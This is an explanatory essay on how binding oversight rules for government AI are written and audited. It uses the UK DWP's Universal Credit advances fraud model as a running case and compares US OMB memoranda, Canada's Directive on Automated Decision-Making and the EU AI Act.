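# Binding oversight rules for government AI: how they are written and how compliance is checked

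## What a binding rule on government AI contains, and what checking it involves

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting benefit claims, matching faces, picking out tax returns and analysing military intelligence. Governments have begun to write rules for their own use of it. Some of these rules are statements of principle, while others bind the body using the AI through directives from the centre of government, regulations, statutes or contracts with suppliers. Codification means writing an oversight requirement into one of these binding instruments. Most such requirements concern safeguards, which are technical or human measures meant to prevent or correct harmful results. Examples include a bias test before launch and a person who reviews each decision.

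A binding rule on government AI is worth little if nobody can check whether an agency has followed it. Whether anyone can check depends at least as much on the rule's wording as on the auditor's skill.

### A model that flags benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry responsible for benefits, uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and in 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes the process. The benefit system sends the details of a request to the model in real time, and the model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. A member of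 staff then reviews the available information on high-risk requests, mixed with a control group of other requests, and approves or declines each advance. The reviewer does not see a risk score or learn that a model made the referral. A claimant whom DWP turns down can apply again or appeal in the usual way.

The model has been in use since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British central government. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled around one million people in a year. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the MPs who scrutinise public spending, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the model's direct yield at under £5 million over three years,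 from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model had flagged them. Schofield argued that the department's tighter controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud indirectly. The department has since sent the same MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July.

DWP relies heavily on the human decision-maker in this process. It describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" in both the register entry and the fairness assessment it published in July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

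### The ladder of legal force

Whether DWP could quickly drop that safeguard depends on where the requirement comes from. The instruments below run from weakest to strongest, except for contract terms, which come last because they don't fit neatly into that ranking.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Nobody in law | The body that adopted them | Nobody, though critics can cite them |
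| Executive directive | Agencies under the executive that issued it | The executive, without a legislature | The executive itself; courts rarely |
| Regulation | Whoever falls under the parent statute | The issuing body, by the procedure the law lays down | Courts, and any regulator with the power |
| Statute | Whoever the legislature names, ministries included | The legislature | Courts, and any body the statute empowers |
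| Contract terms | The supplier and the agency that buys | The two parties, by agreement | Mostly the agency, as the buyer |

The United States has examples of most of these. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the early ones in its AI accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By then, 46 countries had adopted five principles for trustworthy AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the US Department of Defense had adopted five ethical principles. An executive order of December 2020 went further by directing civilian agencies to follow nine principles.

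Executive directives can be detailed but short-lived. President Biden's order of October 2023 contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and by April the White House budget office had replaced the two memoranda on how agencies should govern and buy AI. Congress voted on none of these actions. The replacement memorandum on AI use still binds agencies. It includes the "minimum practices", which are the risk management steps agencies must complete for AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety.

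In July 2025 GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Many of them exist to promote AI, train staff or set up offices, so the total is a poor measure of oversight. The requirement that each agency list its AI uses every year is one of the few that an outside checker could use as a starting point.

A regulation, on this ladder, is a rule that a ministry or regulator makes under a power the legislature has given it. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it belongs on the statute rung because the EU's legislature passed it. Contract terms often extend a directive to a company that the directive could not bind by itself. For example, US agencies must make sure that their contracts for large language models comply with the administration's "unbiased AI principles". Such terms would not affect the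 British advances model, since DWP reports no third-party involvement in it.

### Six parts of a checkable rule

A rule can be legally binding without giving anyone a way to check compliance. The requirements in the 2020 executive order included that agencies' AI be "accurate, reliable, and effective", but two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same system meets that standard. An auditor compares evidence with a stated criterion, so the drafter has to supply the criterion and make sure the evidence will exist. The rule therefore needs to state six things: whom it covers, what triggers the duty, what those covered must do, what record they must leave, who verifies compliance, and what follows a breach.

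A rule's coverage is often disputed, including whether it applies to contractors and trials. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that DWP was testing another model in November 2026 to help choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review. A rule for "deployed" systems might not cover this model until the trial ended, although the people in the trial would be real claimants. Civil AI rules also usually exempt national security systems, which governments run for military or intelligence purposes.

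The wording of a rule's trigger determines which models the rule covers. In October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what the results were by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Ten months earlier, the department's register entry had described a model that refers requests for advances to staff because of their fraud risk. Both statements can be true, because a request for an advance is not a claim, a check before payment is perhaps not an investigation, and "directly" could exclude referrals that pass through a member of staff. But a rule whose trigger copied the minister's phrase would arguably miss both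 the advances model and the new one. A trigger such as "whenever a model's output decides which people staff examine" would cover both.

The duty has to name an act that someone either performed or did not. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out how US agencies should control their own operations. It distinguishes policies, which state what management expects, from procedures, which are the actions that carry out those policies. Much AI guidance sets policies without specifying procedures.

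An auditor also needs case-level logs, which are separate from published information and can stay confidential as long as the rule gives the auditor a right to see them. DWP's public register entry withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the frequency and scale of its use, citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the exemption for law enforcement. There may be good reason for that, since fraudsters could use the details. But without the logs, even simple questions go unanswered. Schofield's letter gives the number of flagged requests that staff rejected, but without the scale of use, a reader of both documents cannot work out how often reviewers disagreed with the model.

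Drafters most readily leave out the last two parts, the verifier and the consequence. A rule without them can work for a while if the agency is conscientious, but it is then hard to say in what sense the rule is binding.

### Rewriting "a human must oversee the system"

Suppose a directive told DWP only that a human must oversee the advances model. An auditor could not tell which human the directive meant, and DWP could name either the reviewer or the analysts who prepare the fairness assessment. The reviewer decides each referred request but does not know that a model is involved, and so can hardly be overseeing it. The analysts study the model, but they work with totals and do not decide anybody's request.

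The auditor also could not say what counts as overseeing. GAO borrows a distinction from Singapore's model framework for AI governance. With a human "in the loop", the system only recommends and a person makes each final decision. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over. Both arrangements satisfy the sentence, though in the second the person might go a year without stepping in. The sentence also doesn't specify when oversight must happen, so looking at the file after a complaint might count. It doesn't require a record, so the auditor would have to rely on interviews. It also sets no consequence if the auditor concludes that nobody oversaw anything.

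A version with all six parts might run like this (the numbers are placeholders):

1. This rule covers DWP and any contractor that handles requests for advances on its behalf, in trials as well as in live service.
2. The duty arises each time a statistical or machine-learning model selects a request for checking, and before anyone refuses that request.
3. A trained member of staff with authority to approve the payment must examine the claimant's evidence and decide. The fact of the referral is not a ground for refusal.
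4. The department must log the source of the referral, the reviewer's identity, the times at which the reviewer opened and closed the file, the decision and the reasons, and must keep the log for three years.
5. The department's internal auditors must test a sample of logged decisions every year, and the National Audit Office may inspect any of them.
6. A refusal without a complete log entry has no effect, and the department must decide the request afresh within two working days. If more than 2% of the year's sample fail, the department must suspend the model until the internal auditors confirm a repair.

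Under the rewritten rule, an auditor can fail the department on specific facts. The training requirement in the third item, for instance, would currently expose a gap, because DWP answered the question about required training in the register entry with "N/A". That may mean only that staff need no special training for a tool they never see and that their ordinary training covers the rest, but the department would have to show this.

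The longer version has drawbacks. It fits one process, and a department that redesigned the process would need an amendment, which is easy for a directive but slow for a statute. One compromise is to put the duty, the verifier and the consequence in the statute and leave the log fields to a regulation. Precision also encourages minimal compliance, since a reviewer can open a file, wait, type a stock reason and produce a perfect log entry. The six parts make it possible to check whether the review took place, which is a weaker test than whether it did any good.

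### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

These three words refer to checks that address different questions, though people use them loosely for any look at how a system is doing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment, typically of compliance with standards fixed beforehand. In a compliance audit, the standard is the rule, and the auditor checks whether the body did what the rule requires.

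An evaluation measures how well a system performs or what effects it has, by a standard the evaluator may choose. DWP's fairness assessment is an example. The department's analysts compared one group with another on the share of requests the model flagged and the share of flagged requests that staff then refused. For each measure, they divided the first group's share by the comparison group's and treated any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model flagged a larger share of requests from some age groups than from the comparison group, but a smaller share of those flags proved right, and DWP decided to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysts could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. The assessment is informative, but it is not an audit, because the department chose the test, ran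 it on its own model and decided how to respond to the results.

Monitoring is managers' routine checking of a system in use. In its AI framework, GAO advises agencies to decide how often they will check, set in advance how much "drift" they will accept, and document every correction. Drift is a gradual change in incoming data, or in the relationship between data and outcomes, that makes a trained model less accurate. In its internal control standards, GAO treats monitoring as part of management's own system of control and places external auditors and inspectors general outside that system. This separation is useful because auditors have to judge the quality of an agency's monitoring, among other things.

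Several kinds of auditor may do the judging.

- Internal auditors work for the body they examine, know it well and seldom publish.
- An inspector general is a watchdog inside a US agency who reports both to the agency's head and to Congress.
- A national audit office, such as GAO or the NAO, audits the executive from outside.
- A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess whether certain high-risk products or AI systems meet the legal requirements.
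- Regulators and monitoring bodies check one area of law, such as data protection or equal treatment, across many organisations.
- Journalists, academics and campaign groups audit without any mandate, working from whatever they can obtain.

How far each is independent of the body under audit varies a good deal.

### Design, implementation, operation

An auditor who reports that "safeguards are in place" could mean that a safeguard exists on paper, that the agency has put it into use, or that it worked throughout a period. Public auditors have long distinguished between these claims. The fullest American statement of the distinction is in GAO's internal control standards, known as the Green Book. The standards are based on the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982, which requires executive agencies to set up internal controls that follow the standards and each agency head to report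 every year on whether the agency's controls comply. The standards apply to operations and legal compliance as well as money, so a human reviewer whom an agency assigns to satisfy an AI rule is a control in GAO's sense.

At the design level, GAO requires more than a safeguard written down on paper. A design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone carried it out as intended. The auditor therefore has to ask what the safeguard is for. DWP's design looks reasonable as protection against wrongful refusal, because a person with the full file makes the decision without a score to sway them. But it cannot protect against unequal scrutiny, because the model has already selected which requests to hold up before the reviewer opens the file. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the disparity in referrals by age unchanged.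 The delay is short, with a median of one day for requests that staff go on to approve.

Implementation means that the agency has put the control into operation. An auditor might check this by following a single referral from the model to the reviewer's screen, or by asking to see the staff rota. One good example is enough to show that the control is in place, but not whether it operated during the rest of the year.

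To assess operating effectiveness, GAO's evaluator must determine whether people applied the control at the relevant times during the period, how consistently they did so, who applied it or by what means, and whether they applied it as designed. Only this level requires a test of operation, in which the auditor examines records from across the period, usually a sample of them. If an agency used substantially different controls at different times, the evaluator must test each one separately. GAO also counts it as a deficiency in operation when the person performing the control lacks the authority or competence to do it properly, so a nominal reviewer who cannot in practice overrule the system would fail on that ground. A control cannot operate effectively unless the agency has first designed and implemented it well. Passing all three levels gives what GAO calls reasonable assurance, not certainty.

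There is less public evidence about the advances model at each higher level. The register entry documents a design. The 7,000 rejections show that staff do turn some requests down, which is evidence of implementation and a little more. The IMA, an outside body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, took up concerns that the model disadvantaged certain nationalities, visited DWP and saw classified material. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it said it was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that effective safeguards are in place. The first finding concerns design, but the second could apply to any level, and the IMA's published summary does not describe anyone testing individual decisions.

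GAO's AI accountability framework applies the same approach to AI. It groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives questions and audit procedures for each. Unlike the Green Book, it has no statute behind it, so agencies are free to ignore it. The practice on human supervision has three questions, which loosely match the levels: how the agency considered the right degree of human involvement, what procedures it established, and to what extent it followed them. For evidence, GAO tells auditors to collect procedures, test plans, operational documents and assessments of how work is divided between staff and system, and to interview developers, managers and test users. Most of this evidence bears on the first two questions. For the third, the best evidence would be the files of real cases that reviewers decided, which GAO's list does not expressly include.

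## The case for executive directives

US agencies must follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, whereas GAO's accountability framework is voluntary. Supporters of executive directives argue that the officials who run a benefits system know which decisions its models affect, what data they depend on and what would go wrong if somebody switched the models off, while a legislature has to learn most of this from the same officials. The executive can also rewrite a directive without waiting for a vote when the technology changes. And because the duties in a directive are management duties, much like those on budgets or computer security, the executive can make them stricter for a model that assesses asylum seekers than for one that sorts post.

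The Trump administration's main argument is speed. When OMB replaced the Biden-era memoranda in April 2025, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a "widening gap" in agencies' adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement in a White House release (2025). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI would now follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that the new policy will produce uneven protection across agencies, but agrees that agencies need room to judge risk for themselves, since a clinical tool and a benefits model do different kinds of harm.

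An executive can move faster than a legislature, but Congress acted first on agencies' use of AI. In December 2020 it passed the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to issue guidance on the subject. Three years later, GAO reported that OMB had still not done so, and that agencies therefore could not write the compliance plans that depended on the guidance. OMB issued it in March 2024.

### M-25-21 and the statutes behind it

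The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21, which OMB director Russell Vought signed on 3 April 2025. The memorandum applies to executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulators, and to AI that others develop or run on an agency's behalf.

Two statutes support OMB's AI guidance. The 2020 Act requires each agency to publish a plan for complying with the guidance every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022, requires each agency to produce a yearly inventory of its AI uses, known as the use case inventory. Congress thus made sure that some rules would exist but left their content largely to OMB.

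### Which systems count as high-impact

The heavier duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to employment or housing, access to critical government services, health and safety, infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. Officials must therefore judge how much a decision depends on the output and how significant its effects are.

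OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. However, a footnote allows that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, as long as its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. OMB does not define how to measure when a basis becomes "principal", such as by the share of cases in which staff follow the output.

To limit disputes over which uses are high-impact, OMB lists 15 categories that it presumes qualify. They include robots whose movements could injure people, medical diagnosis, biometric identification by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals, decisions about federal jobs, and the detection of fraud against government services. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition needs no approval from outside the agency but must notify its chief AI officer in writing. That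 officer can reverse the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination with the justification.

The presumption also has a gap, because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the listed fields. That condition is half of the definition the presumption is meant to help apply. An official could argue that a merely advisory tool falls outside the presumption and needs no written rebuttal.

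The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has since shown how many uses the test can leave out of the high-impact category. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM takes the view that an output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own review then supplies the justification. On this reasoning, OPM treats several uses as generally not high-impact, including résumé screening and summaries of candidates. But if officials in practice ratify the output without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. It should do the same with a score that nobody can trace back to the applicant's answers.

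OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the guidance was for "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed all AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not be classified as high-impact.

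That objection seems right. OPM's reading also makes human review both one of the safeguards for high-impact AI and a reason not to apply them. An agency that relies on review to take a system out of the high-impact category is no longer required to do the testing and monitoring that might reveal that its reviewers hardly ever depart from the system's output. OPM does advise agencies to sample results for accuracy, and agencies that use its model wording commit to revisiting a determination if audits show that the review is not working. But OPM offers that wording as a convenience and says it does not intend to add to what M-25-21 requires.

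### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact system, OMB requires an agency to do the following:

1. Test the AI before deployment against expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must use another method, such as querying the service and studying its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it over the system's life.
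3. Monitor the system for falling performance and for harmful effects, including possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, periodically and on that specific system.
5. Provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, for which an existing appeals process will do.
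7. Let end users and the public submit feedback, and use it.

Some of these requirements would be much easier to audit than others. Those for monitoring, oversight, appeals and feedback all have qualifiers such as "where feasible" or "when appropriate", and the duty to provide "suitable" oversight is little more specific than "a human must oversee the system". OMB does not say who must oversee the system, how often, or what record they must leave.

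The impact assessment is the most precise of the seven requirements. It must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, the timetable for reassessment, and its costs. It must also include an independent reviewer's findings and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. An auditor can check in an afternoon that all of these are present, but judging the quality of the analysis takes longer.

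The reviewer works inside the agency but must not have taken part in developing the system. The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps, and the agency must put these comments in the file and show them to the official who signs. OMB's memorandum does not give the reviewer power to stop a deployment, and it does not bar the reviewer from reporting to the same manager as the developers. This arrangement could work well in agencies with a strong culture of internal review. In other agencies, the reviewer's main protection is that the comments stay on file.

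The signature identifies one person who accepted the risk. OMB wants risks accepted at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results of the programme that uses the AI. Such officials know the work and will have to deal with a failure. They may also be under pressure to process more cases with fewer staff, which gives them a reason to accept a risk that a more distant official would refuse. An auditor can question a named person, which is an improvement on a department's collective approval.

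### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

OMB exempts pilot programmes from the seven practices under four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

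For systems beyond the pilot stage, the chief AI officer can issue a written waiver exempting a particular system from one or more practices. The officer can do so only if complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical agency operations. The officer must base the decision on a risk assessment of that system in its context, cannot delegate it, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. If it has no active waivers or determinations, it must publish that fact.

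The conditions for a waiver are stricter than those for deciding that a system is not high-impact. Even a waiver of a single practice needs the chief AI officer's personal decision and a yearly certification. A determination that the system falls outside the definition lifts all seven practices, can come from any "appropriate" official, and needs no yearly certification. An agency that finds the practices burdensome therefore has good reason to check whether the system falls outside the definition before it asks for a waiver.

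Oversight also depends heavily on the chief AI officers, whom the White House describes as "change agents and AI advocates" and assigns to promote adoption. They also certify pilots, grant waivers and can reverse a determination. Combining these roles saves time and leaves decisions to someone who understands the technology, but it makes the agency's main advocate for AI responsible for restraining it.

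OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. An agency whose system does not comply "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", which is a clear consequence by the standards of AI policy. The memorandum is weak at detecting noncompliance, because OMB relies on what agencies put in their inventories or report when asked, and it does not assign an outside body to check.

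### What the memorandum leaves out

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, for which OMB points to separate defence and intelligence policies. It also exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and excuses the Department of Defense from listing its individual AI uses. A later presidential memorandum for national security agencies directs them towards closer partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

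Simple software can also fall outside the requirements, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. An agency could therefore use a hand-made points formula to reject applicants without having to follow any of the seven practices.

In a footnote, OMB describes the memorandum as a set of internal rules for agencies that gives the public neither rights nor obligations. If an agency denied someone a benefit without the human review that OMB requires, that person would need another basis for a legal claim, such as the statute that governs the benefit. Agencies answer to OMB for compliance, and the people affected by their decisions have no formal role in that oversight.

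### What changed from M-24-10

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Shalanda Young issued on 28 March 2024. OMB had published a draft the previous November and received 208 written submissions, which it answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

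The older memorandum had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and the new one merged them. Anex-Ries, the critic of the OPM guidance, thought a single determination would be "significantly easier" for agencies, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. According to Langevin's comparison, both memoranda include impact assessments, testing before deployment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and waivers.

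Most of the requirements that M-25-21 dropped had served the public. Langevin finds that M-24-10 required agencies to give plain-language public notice of AI systems, notify affected individuals and offer ways to opt out. It also told agencies to identify and mitigate effects on equity and to monitor for discrimination. M-25-21 imposes none of these specific duties, though agencies must still document potential effects on civil rights and plan how to mitigate them. Independent review used to involve the chief AI officer or an advisory board, but an uninvolved colleague can now do it. The exemption for pilots and the signed risk acceptance are new. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) adds that the list of presumed uses no longer includes election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent.

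Later memoranda have built on M-25-21 without amending the text Vought signed. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added terms for buying language models but did not change the minimum practices. That memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. OPM states that M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with OPM's hiring guidance, though OPM's reading of "principal basis" has arguably narrowed M-25-21's reach in hiring.

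### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government also regulates itself by directive, but leaves less to the judgement of the official who classifies the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* first took effect in April 2019. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, so officials don't have to decide whether the output is a principal basis for the decision. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision, and that simple rule-based software counts when it replaces or assists judgement. About 97 institutions fall under the directive. It excludes the tax agency, because of the agency's founding statute, and national security systems.

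Before launch, the department must complete and publish the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points are for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about the system's impact. The rest are for questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks.

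If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score is:

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum (61 points or fewer)
- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is at least 80% of its maximum (62 points or more)

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four impact levels. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
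|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with published findings | At least one expert, with published findings | At least two experts, with published findings |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation | Notice, plus published documentation |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
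| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive again in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. As of May 2026, the level still determined the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement.

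The department supplies all the answers behind its score, so the score is less objective than it looks. A system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, sits at Level III, where a human must make every final decision. If the department also collects 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, where final decisions no longer require a human. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it gives departments a lower risk score for not knowing.

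Publication gives some protection against generous scoring, because outsiders can read the answers, and departments must be ready to support them with documents. Canada also requires decisions on exceptions to be made further from the programme than the United States does. If a Canadian department cannot meet a requirement, two of its senior officials must approve a request for an exception before it goes to a central review board. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer can grant the waiver and report it afterwards.

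### The advances model under both sets of rules

Suppose a US agency ran DWP's model for flagging advances. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the agency would start by presuming the model is high-impact. An official who wanted to rebut that presumption could borrow OPM's reasoning, although OPM wrote it for hiring. The argument would be stronger for this model than for nearly all other tools, because DWP hides the model from its reviewers, so the output can hardly be the basis of a refusal.

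But a flagged request is held up only because of the output. The dispute would then be about whether the delay has a "significant effect" on access to a government benefit. The typical delay is only one day, but people ask for advances because they have no money. OPM accepts that delaying a job offer affects a person's access to employment. Two conscientious officials could disagree, and if the presumption were overturned, none of the seven practices would apply.

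If it held, the agency would already have some of the material. DWP's fairness assessment would count towards monitoring, and the existing appeal would probably satisfy the sixth practice. The agency would still need an uninvolved reviewer and a signature. Training would be awkward, because OMB expects operators to learn to interpret the AI's output and DWP deliberately hides that output from its reviewers. The second model, which DWP was testing in November 2026, might qualify for the pilot exemption. OMB requires an opt-out only "when possible", which matters here because a fraud check that claimants could opt out of would be useless.

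There would be little doubt that Canada's directive applies. The Government of Canada lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as an example of a use within scope, and it treats a live trial with real clients the same way as a full launch. The impact level would depend on answers to 106 questions, which only the department could give. Level II is a reasonable guess, since the directive associates that level with short-term, likely reversible effects, and a claimant can apply again or appeal.

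At Level II, the department would have to publish an expert's findings before launch and tell applicants that an automated system is involved in the decision. It would also have to give staff documentation on how the system works, though it could still conceal which requests the model had picked. It would not have to keep the human decision-maker, whom DWP calls the ultimate safeguard. For this model, Canada's rules would reliably impose modest duties on the department, while the American rules could impose heavier ones or none, depending on a written determination.

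### One administration can undo another's rules

One objection to directives is that the next government can withdraw them. M-24-10 lasted a year and six days. Its compliance deadline was 1 December 2024, and M-25-21 moved the deadline to April 2026, so an agency that had missed the first date gained another 16 months. An official who expects the rules to disappear after an election also has less reason to spend money on meeting them.

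Defenders reply that most of the rules survived. Brookings argues that OMB reinforced the Biden-era structure when it could have dismantled it, and that agencies' spending on AI experts, review processes and inventories therefore kept its value. Chief AI officers, governance boards, impact assessments and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems all remained in place after the new president rescinded the order behind them on taking office.

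This reply is partly right, but the practices that survived were not a random sample. Most are ones a manager might want anyway, such as testing a product before launch and training the people who use it. OMB dropped notice and opt-outs, which help the people affected but mainly create work for the agency. Some of the continuity also came from Congress. The 2020 and 2022 statutes require the annual inventory and published compliance plans, so OMB could not have abolished them by memorandum.

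One change of president is also weak evidence for a general rule, and Canada's experience adds little. Its government has completed four reviews of its directive, and the 2023 and 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency and accountability. But the Liberal Party governed throughout, so nobody has yet seen what a successor government hostile to the directive would do.

A government can also weaken a directive by changing how it interprets it, as OPM's critics think has happened in federal hiring. This attracts less attention than repeal because the text stays the same. But a future OMB could also restore public notice and opt-outs with another memorandum, as quickly as this one removed them.

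## The case for statutes

Supporters of statutes think that directives are too easy to change. They argue that a government should not be able to waive the limits on its own power, so a legislature should set those limits, outsiders should be able to enforce them, and repealing them should require a public vote. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) calls it unwise to rely on the executive to govern its own AI in good faith.

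O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that the soldiers and civil servants whom AI might replace have good reason to resist an abuse of power. They must obey the law, often disagree with the president and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built only to obey would have no such reason to resist, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. If that is right, AI differs from budgets and computer security because adopting it can remove a check on the executive. The argument is stronger for systems that replace officials than for the DWP advances model, which picks files for officials to read.

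Statutes of this kind are still rare. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and 28 have an independent oversight body. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections added since the index's first edition. This makes it the most important example of the statutory approach, although most of its duties on public bodies do not yet apply.

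### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions expressly include public authorities (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A ministry that builds its own model is both a provider and a deployer.

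The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. For public bodies, these are mostly systems for uses listed in its third annex. The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before launch and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception.

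Before first using most listed systems, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives the reason, which is that private bodies also provide services of a public nature, in fields such as healthcare and housing. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lists what the assessment must describe:

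- the process in which the body will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. The body must update the assessment when it considers an element out of date, and in similar cases it can rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's. Article 27 does not require the independent reviewer or signed risk acceptance that OMB does, but it ensures that an outside regulator receives the results without having to request them.

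*Article 26* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) contains the everyday duties. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is more useful to an auditor than OMB's "suitable" oversight, because the auditor can ask for training records and for proof that the reviewer can overrule the system. But Article 26 does not set how often anyone must look at an output or what record they must leave.

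Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where they control them, for at least six months. An auditor who visits once a year may therefore find that some of the year's logs have been deleted. The logs may also record the system's score but not what the reviewer did with it.

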